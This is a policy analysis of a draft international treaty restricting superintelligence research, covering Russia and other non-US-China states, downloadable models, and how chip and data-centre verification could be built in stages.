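Even in a lawful war, an attacker may strike a data centre only if it contributes effectively to military action, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A large commercial site may serve hospitals and banks as well as the forbidden project. The draft requires members to minimise such harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than the existing rule.

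Drafters could avoid much of this trouble by leaving force out of the treaty. They could list the peaceful responses in detail, such as freezing assets, withholding chip licences and matching a forbidden training run, and state what level of violation would trigger each. Scher and colleagues prefer an explicit military threat because they think clarity strengthens deterrence. But even without Article XII, governments would keep whatever right of self-defence they already have, and a treaty that did not authorise members to bomb one another would be easier to sign.

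## Russia, and states outside the treaty

Most proposals for limiting AI, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, depend on a bargain between the United States and China. Each government would have only one rival to inspect and keep its secrets from. If Russia joined as an equal, there would be three pairs of rivals instead of one, and one more member of the council would have a veto.

If any member's departure would end the treaty, adding members makes it less likely to last. Suppose each member has a 3 percent chance of leaving in any year (an invented figure). The treaty would then have a 54 percent chance of lasting ten years with two members, and a 40 percent chance with three. Drafters could avoid much of this risk by stating that the treaty continues between the United States and China if Russia leaves.

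Numerical limits also become harder to agree on. Two rivals can accept equal numbers, but a government with two rivals may want as many weapons as both combined. If the three totals are a, b and c, two governments can both have this only if a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c, which requires c to be zero. A total ban on research avoids the problem because everyone's limit is zero. A cap on the chips that armed forces may keep for their own use would raise the same problem again.

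A third party could also help by using its own satellites and spies to confirm or dispute an accusation. But Washington might not trust Moscow to be impartial. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the Kremlin said it viewed China's position on arms control with understanding, according to Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026).

### Russia's chips, models and researchers

*The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026), from the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, concedes that the United States and China will most likely keep their lead. It calls Russia a "secondary AI power", level with Singapore and Japan in the number of cloud clusters with AI chips. That count probably overstates Russia's capacity, because it ignores the size of the clusters.

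Russia makes no advanced chips and built its AI supercomputers before the war in Ukraine, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Yandex, the country's leading internet company, owned three of the best known, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that drone attacks in October put all three out of service. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit that month, belonging to Yandex and the state-owned bank Sberbank, held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity and that full repairs could take six months.

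Sberbank has obtained only 9,000 graphics processors since the 2022 invasion, according to 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site that is not a neutral source. The table compares these stocks with a cluster that Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, plans to build with up to 300 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. It assumes eight chips per server and uses the same chip speed as the earlier examples.

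| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three supercomputers before the attacks | About 1,200 | 24 days | 66 years |
| Freedom Holding's planned cluster | About 5,500 | 5 days | 14 years |
| Sberbank's 9,000, if each matched an H100 | 9,000 | 3 days | 9 years |

Any of these could exceed the draft treaty's training limit within a month, but none could complete a frontier-sized training run in a useful time. Russia may also have secret military computers, though it would have had the same trouble buying chips for them.

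China is now Russia's main supplier of graphics processors and other advanced parts. China and Hong Kong accounted for about 22 percent of these imports in 2021 and later for 92 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The analysis shows where the shipments came from, so some of the parts could be Western ones that dealers resold. Russia's access to China's own best chips is less certain. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May to ask about them, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the talks were inconclusive.

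Russia also depends on Chinese software. Some leading Russian models are adaptations of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although Sberbank released new versions of its GigaChat model in November. At least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 and have not come back. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in the Russian technology sector, estimates that the country has lost 70 to 80 percent of its most talented AI workers.

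Russia's military AI needs much less of this. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that searched for targets by itself using a small Nvidia computer. Putin has called limits on the use of AI in security a question of "humanity's survival", according to Kommersant's *Приятно познакомиться, ИИ-царь!* (2026). But Russia and the United States effectively blocked work on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026).

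### Is Russia too far behind to matter?

On these numbers, Russia could not build a superintelligence soon by itself. Whether that stays true over a treaty lasting decades depends on algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after about two years, 9,000 H100s could match today's frontier run with a year of training. But most past progress came from American and Chinese laboratories, which would have stopped this research under the treaty. Russia would have to make its own advances with a depleted workforce and with research spending that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010.

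Russian intelligence could try to take a shortcut by stealing the weights of the best American or Chinese models. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. A stolen model would bring Russia level with where the leaders were when they stopped their research, and Russia could then use it to do more research on whatever chips it had. This route looks slow because Russia would still have far fewer chips than the other two countries, but a treaty that ignored Russia would leave it open.

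Russia might matter most as a host for another country's secret AI research. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks, military aircraft or chemical weapons after the First World War. During the 1920s Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews, and tested poison gas, at sites in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. A Chinese project with 100,000 H100s could similarly move to Siberia. It would still violate a US-China treaty, but American inspectors would have no right to visit the site. They would have to notice that the chips were missing from China's inventory, or find the building by satellite. China would have the same worry about American chips in Britain or the Gulf.

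The other parties could not easily force Russia to stop prohibited AI research. Russia could veto UN sanctions, and because it has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads by most outside estimates, a threat to bomb its data centres would not be very believable. Ukraine has attacked Russian data centres without causing a nuclear war, but it did so during a long conventional war, and an American missile strike would carry a greater risk of nuclear war.

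Russia is weak enough in AI that the United States and China should not let it delay a bargain between them for years, but inspections should still cover Russian territory.

### How the three governments have kept earlier treaties

Russia has a record of carrying out banned activities where inspectors could not look. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and objected in turn to American missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could settle the dispute by visiting a site. Inspections under a research ban meant to last for decades should continue for as long as the ban does.

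Inspectors confirmed that by September 2017 Russia had destroyed the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Soviet scientists developed, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement. If Britain is right, Russia kept chemical weapons it had not declared. The Soviet Union had earlier hidden its whole biological weapons programme.

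New START shows that a country can also stop inspections while promising to keep to a treaty's limits. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 18 inspections a year. The system worked until the pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to keep to the warhead limit. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and then asking to inspect them. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data.

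Moscow could make the same complaint about data centres. It would be unlikely to show American inspectors the centres' power lines and cooling systems while it suspected that Washington might pass the details to Kyiv. A three-power treaty would therefore be very difficult while the war in Ukraine continues. The treaty would also need sanctions exemptions for inspectors' visas, flights and payments.

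New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin had offered to keep the limits for a year if the United States did too, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026). In that Russian state media report, Moscow's UN envoy in Geneva blames Washington for the treaty's end. The Americans wanted a better agreement that included China. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that there was no dialogue six months after the treaty expired. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

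The three leaders promised at Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). A week before the summit, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals. The declaration does not mention AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*).

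**The United States** more often leaves agreements openly. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. It cited Russian violations as its reason for leaving the last two. It tested a land-based cruise missile of its own within three weeks of leaving the INF Treaty. It also left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

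The United States also has a mixed record on inspections. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention on national security grounds, though the convention gives no such right. Chinese and Russian negotiators would reasonably ask whether Congress would attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, and whether the next president would stay in it.

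**China** has fewer breaches on its record, partly because it has accepted fewer limits. It never joined the INF Treaty or New START, and it has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. William Yang of the International Crisis Group thinks China was pleased to leave Shenzhen without committing to a three-way nuclear negotiation that it considers unfair (Cole 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*). China admits international inspectors to chemical sites and some civilian nuclear plants. But it has never opened its most important military technology to a rival, so its record gives little evidence of how it would behave if it did.

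### Chip makers, hosts and holdouts

A few smaller states have more control over AI hardware than Russia does. Taiwan and the Netherlands are home to TSMC and ASML, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and machines. These states would have to admit inspectors to their factories, and the draft's restriction on chip research would cost their companies some future business. The council may invite members like these to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they get no vote. They would probably demand one, or compensation.

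Taiwan is the hardest case, because China claims it as part of its territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. But the draft relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors, and Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. Inspectors from other countries might be acceptable to both sides.

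**The list of states that host data centres** is longer and growing. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71 percent of the AI compute it tracked at the end of 2025. But some of their chips are abroad, where only the host government can let inspectors in. Governments are also building their own data centres. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts more government-backed infrastructure projects announced in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

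Kazakhstan is an example of a country that could become important by hosting chips for Russian companies. Its president says Yandex is the country's biggest employer. A new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. If a Russian company rented chips from Freedom Holding and Kazakhstan had not joined the treaty, nobody would inspect those chips. The treaty should therefore require member governments to report compute that their companies rent abroad.

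Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, the American-led AI initiative, and WAICO, its Chinese-led rival, because it needs technology from both powers, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports that no other country belongs to both, and that Washington is signalling Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both for long. If countries have to choose a side now, it will be harder to bring them into a single inspection system later.

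Under the draft, only treaty members could own large clusters of AI chips or factories that make the chips. Members would also get security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans, and, as a last resort, sabotage or force.

The export controls could work much better than today's, because China would enforce them too. A buyer that the United States turned away could no longer go to Huawei. Chinese enforcement would also close the main route by which Russia now gets hardware. Beijing would have to police its trade with a close partner, and American officials would watch the Chinese-Russian border more anxiously than any other.

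The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they forgo nuclear weapons. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at American urging, agreed to sell civilian technology to India anyway. Such exceptions show other countries that a holdout with powerful friends can get the benefits without joining. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty could not tolerate even one failure, since a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. That seems right given their premise, and it is a much higher standard than nuclear controls have met.

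### Models already published for download

A downloaded model is a set of files that runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot cut off a user's access or disable the model remotely. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files on a file-sharing network. Governments could order websites to remove published models, which would make them harder for newcomers to find, but they could not delete copies on unregistered drives.

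Limits on chips would only partly restrict the use of these models. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to run a one-terabyte model. They could also be used to train an old model for a further 10²³ FLOP in about six months. That is the most the draft allows, but a country outside the treaty would not be bound by the limit.

A treaty can prevent the release of better models and keep most chips where inspectors can see them. Someone with 16 chips can run only a few copies of a large model, whereas replacing a laboratory's researchers might take thousands of copies. Russian developers would keep the Chinese models they already have but would stop receiving improved ones. Losing them gives Russia a reason to oppose a US-China treaty, but would also make it less able to continue capabilities research alone.

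### Three ways to include Russia

A US-China core that others join later would have the fewest vetoes and would cover the leading laboratories and most of the chips. Its weakness is that Russia would have to accept rules others had written. Scher and colleagues recognise that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. Until Russia joined, inspectors could not enter its territory.

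If the three powers negotiated a single treaty from the start, Russia would have a reason to defend it, and inspectors could enter Russian sites from the first day. But insisting on all three could leave no treaty at all. When New START ended, Washington was holding out for an agreement that included China, and so far it has no agreement with Russia or China. Russia would also presumably ask for relief from chip sanctions, which would tie the AI treaty to the war in Ukraine.

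Separate agreements between each pair of countries would follow the Cold War pattern, in which Washington and Moscow each checked the other's compliance. Inspections in China could then continue during a dispute between the United States and Russia. However, the three agreements could restrict different research. The agreement between China and Russia would probably have the least intrusive inspections, and Washington would have to rely on them to learn whether either country was hosting the other's restricted research.

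The most workable arrangement is probably a main treaty between the United States and China, with a separate, narrower agreement for Russia. Russia would declare its large clusters, refuse to host foreign projects and accept challenge inspections by both countries. In exchange, it could buy a limited number of chips for declared facilities and vote on matters affecting its own territory, but it could not veto inspections elsewhere.

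Putin might reject this because it treats Russia as a lesser power. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute told Reuters that Putin gained credibility and an "escape from pariah status" at Shenzhen. He may therefore value an equal seat more than chips. The United States and China would lose little by giving him a seat in the council's debates, but a veto would let Russia block an inspection of a Chinese project on Russian soil.

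## The order in which a verification system could be built

A research ban could take effect before engineers finish most of the equipment for checking it, if governments were willing to leave many chips idle in the meantime. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better instruments would then let the data centres reopen. David claims no expertise, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check.

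Idle chips are much easier to check than busy ones because they draw little power, but leaving chips idle is very expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the world's 22 million H100-equivalents would have cost roughly $690 billion, though newer chips give more performance for the money. How developed the verification instruments are therefore mostly determines how much AI people could keep using, and so how willing governments would be to sign.

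On its first day, the treaty would need a list of chips and sites, inspectors with a legal right to enter the sites, enough approved buildings to hold the chips, and a safe way for staff to report violations. Devices that check what chips in use are computing could come later.

### Six stages without dates

Scher and colleagues sketch one route to their agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It has no timetable.

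1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Senior officials get secure lines to one another. Each government announces major training runs in advance and sends the other a confidential yearly report on its most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres.
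3. The two governments lead negotiations on the ban and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The ban takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September cover only part of the first two stages. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the governments use the dialogue to share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control.

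The third stage seems too late to begin joint tests of chip monitoring. Some of the equipment needs years of work, and engineers could start testing it together long before diplomats agree on a limit.

### What could start within months

An incident line needs little new technology. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting existing military channels, such as the Defense Telephone Link, and adding groups of technical officials and company representatives in phases. Deciding who answers the line may be harder. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both countries who know how to test AI lack the authority to run an official channel.

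Each government could also use its own laws to protect whistleblowers, interview researchers and require companies to declare their chips, without waiting for other governments. Scher and colleagues want countries to avoid building covert data centres in the meantime, because these would make a later agreement harder. Scher and Thiergart similarly advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites.

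Moving the chips would take longer than listing them. Scher and colleagues propose converting data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 into a manageable number of sites. Governments could buy the small clusters or offer their owners cheap electricity. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. If small clusters held 5 percent of the world's stock (a share assumed for illustration), buying them at the 2025 price would cost about $34 billion.

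The legal work on a treaty can take months or years. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, it entered into force the following June, and inspections began on 1 July. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 but did not enter into force until April 1997, partly because it needed 65 ratifications. A treaty that starts with two or three members could enter into force much faster than that, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may cause trouble before the technical limits do.

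### What needs years of engineering

Some chip checks could be ready in about a year. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods that American officials, exporters or outside auditors could introduce in that time to check where a chip is, who is using it and what for. The methods are for enforcing export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor a future agreement.

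The table combines their estimate with those Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024. All the times are estimates, and those marked "guess" are rough judgements made for this comparison.

| Part of the system | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Incident line, whistleblower channels and interviews | Months | Guess |
| Declarations of chips and sites | Months | Guess |
| Physical inspections and cameras | Could start at once if states admit inspectors | Scher and Thiergart |
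| Checks on exported chips | About 1 year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Software that recognises approved work from power use and data traffic | Under 2 years, and perhaps months or years to mass-produce the meters | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including the time to spread them through the world's stock | Scher and Thiergart |
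| Chips that can do only inference | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work | Scher and Thiergart |
| Security that keeps the most capable states from stealing model weights | Possibly many years | Scher and Thiergart |

These periods are counted from the start of serious work, so two years of waiting may not have brought any device two years closer. Harack and colleagues allow five years for checking data-centre computation, which is among the longest periods in the table. They also expect research and policy work done now to reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

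Slow links look like the best early investment, because engineers could adapt existing equipment. But at one megabit a second, the limit Scher and Thiergart use as an example, loading the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 onto a group of chips would take about 75 days. They therefore suggest a switch that allows a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used those periods for training.

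The trusted data centre may take the longest to finish. Both governments would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, from Nvidia to the memory makers, had hidden a weakness in the hardware. Open-source processors offer a partial precedent, but they are far less powerful than AI chips.

### Why the instruments need a test of their own

Before relying on a meter in a Chinese data centre, China has to be satisfied that it is not a spying device, and the United States that nobody has tampered with it. Even then, both governments can draw the wrong conclusions from its readings if nobody has calibrated it for local conditions, as happened in the dispute over underground nuclear tests.

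The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts estimated the size of a distant test from its seismic magnitude,

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the local rock. Seismic waves from the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lost less strength on the way than waves from Nevada, so the same bomb produced a larger magnitude. Suppose b is 0.8 and a is 0.4 higher in Kazakhstan (round numbers for illustration). An analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate every Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2. A legal test of 140 kilotons would look like one of about 440. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such geological differences for incorrect American claims that the Soviet Union had cheated.

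The Reagan administration wanted to put its own equipment beside the Soviet bombs. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that an underground explosion sends out a shock wave whose initial speed increases with the yield. The American system, CORRTEX, measured that speed by tracking how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. Moscow preferred seismic measurements, which were less intrusive.

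In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try both methods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, each would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, and methods that proved accurate would go into the treaties. The Joint Verification Experiments took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. At both sites, American and Soviet teams measured the explosion with their own shock-wave equipment.

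The experiments were part of a renegotiation that lasted from 1982 to 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) credits the negotiations with new inspection procedures, changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and useful precedents for further limits. The 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions entered into force in December 1990. Because everyone knew in advance where and when the two bombs would explode, the experiments improved measurements of declared tests but did little to show whether anyone could find a secret one.

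An AI version could be fairly cheap. Each government might run a secret list of jobs on 128 of its own chips, including some training that the treaty would forbid, while the other's engineers tried to identify the jobs from power use and network traffic. Both sides would then reveal their lists and count the engineers' mistakes. 128 H100s would cost about $4 million at the 2025 price. Testing both Nvidia and Huawei chips would matter more than testing many chips, because software calibrated on one brand may misread the other.

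Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for routine monitoring. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code while they recorded the chips, so they would know what the chips were doing. To protect secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site for a while and have limited contact with home. They could then check later readings against their recordings without seeing the code again.

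Panda and McKeon recommend preparing this kind of technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange among verification experts. Russia could contribute its experience from 1988, and if it joined the treaty, it would also have to trust the instruments.

### A proposal with Chinese co-authors

Specialists from the United States, China and Europe have started working together on verification. In November the Safe AI Forum, a group that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The paper calls for governments to turn broad goals such as "keep AI safe" into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "no training run in this building exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP."

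A verification system could combine three complementary approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight would be, roughly, an auditor reading a laboratory's plans, and proof would be a sealed record that lets inspectors repeat part of a training run. Infrastructure would presumably include network taps and secure chips. Combining them makes sense because an auditor may notice a suspicious project missing from the records, and inspectors can use the records to catch an auditor's mistake.

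Shih and colleagues recommend more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) had already described verification as a suitable subject for joint research between rivals.

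The Safe AI Forum paper says that some of the mechanisms are more developed than others, and it does not settle which arrangements would be practical and acceptable to both governments. It covers checking shared safety commitments, which could be much less demanding than a research ban. Chinese and Western specialists wrote it together, which shows that they can agree on a research agenda, but the paper does not commit the Chinese government to letting inspectors into data centres.

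### What pilots inside companies could teach

Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which would allow a useful trial of verification. The evaluators could learn how many people they need, which records they have to see and whether staff will talk to them. The company could also plant violations, such as an unapproved training method, and count how many the evaluators find.

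A small trial would leave a lot of doubt. If evaluators catch all n planted violations, the lowest detection rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

After ten catches out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent. The evaluators would need 59 catches in a row to show that it was above 95 percent, and even that result would apply only to the kinds of cheating the company had thought to plant.

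Competitors might inspect each other more thoroughly. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models. The exchange would have shown how to protect secrets from a tester with a strong commercial reason to want them, although testing a public model reveals much less than inspecting a laboratory.

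Other pilots are further along. According to Lawfare, the confidential testing method piloted by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic could work at scale today. That may be true for a company that wants to cooperate, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law could influence AI rules elsewhere.

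These trials would prove little about a rival state, because the companies have volunteered or can be sued, and the evaluators know which laboratory to visit. A government with a covert project could admit evaluators to its best-known company, do the forbidden work at a military base, and arrest any witnesses.

### What waiting would cost

More years of research before the treaty started would produce better instruments but also give inspectors a harder job. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a covert project that now needs 79,000 H100s to match a frontier run within a year would need only 79,000 / 3ᵗ after t years of waiting. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to a figure Scher and Thiergart cite, so the power needed would fall even faster.

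| Years of waiting | H100-equivalents needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000 | 110 megawatts |
| 2 | 8,800 | 4.8 megawatts |
| 5 | 330 | 43 kilowatts |

The site in the last row would use about as much electricity as 40 American homes, and no satellite could identify it. Progress may be slower than these trends, but nobody would be restraining it before the ban began. If only models well beyond today's are dangerous, a covert project would need more chips than each row of the table lists, but the number would shrink at the same rate.

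The chip count would also have to become more accurate. If the world's stock doubled every year (an invented rate), the chips needed for that covert run would fall from 0.36 percent of the stock to 0.01 percent in two years, so inspectors would need a count 36 times as accurate.

Growth in the chip stock would help in one way if manufacturers built security features into all new chips. After the stock had doubled every year for three years, the older chips would be only an eighth of it. But all 22 million H100-equivalents from 2025 could still exist, and a covert project would need very few of them.

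More capable AI is the hardest change to plan for. Taylor, a former White House official who now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems is already falling behind their abilities. Scher and Thiergart write that today's strongest state hacking operations have the equivalent of about 1,000 people, while future ones might use 100,000 AIs as good as human experts. AI could also help inspectors, for example by finding flaws in their software. But inspectors could not quickly replace a monitoring device already attached to millions of chips, so attackers could exploit a flaw in the hardware for years.

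The dilemma is less severe for chip records than for instruments. A government that records serial numbers and sales now will still have those records when better devices arrive, while each year without a list adds chips that inspectors may never trace. Publishing instrument designs is riskier because, as Scher warns, verification research could also help evaders. But if the designs were kept secret, rival governments would find it harder to trust the instruments.
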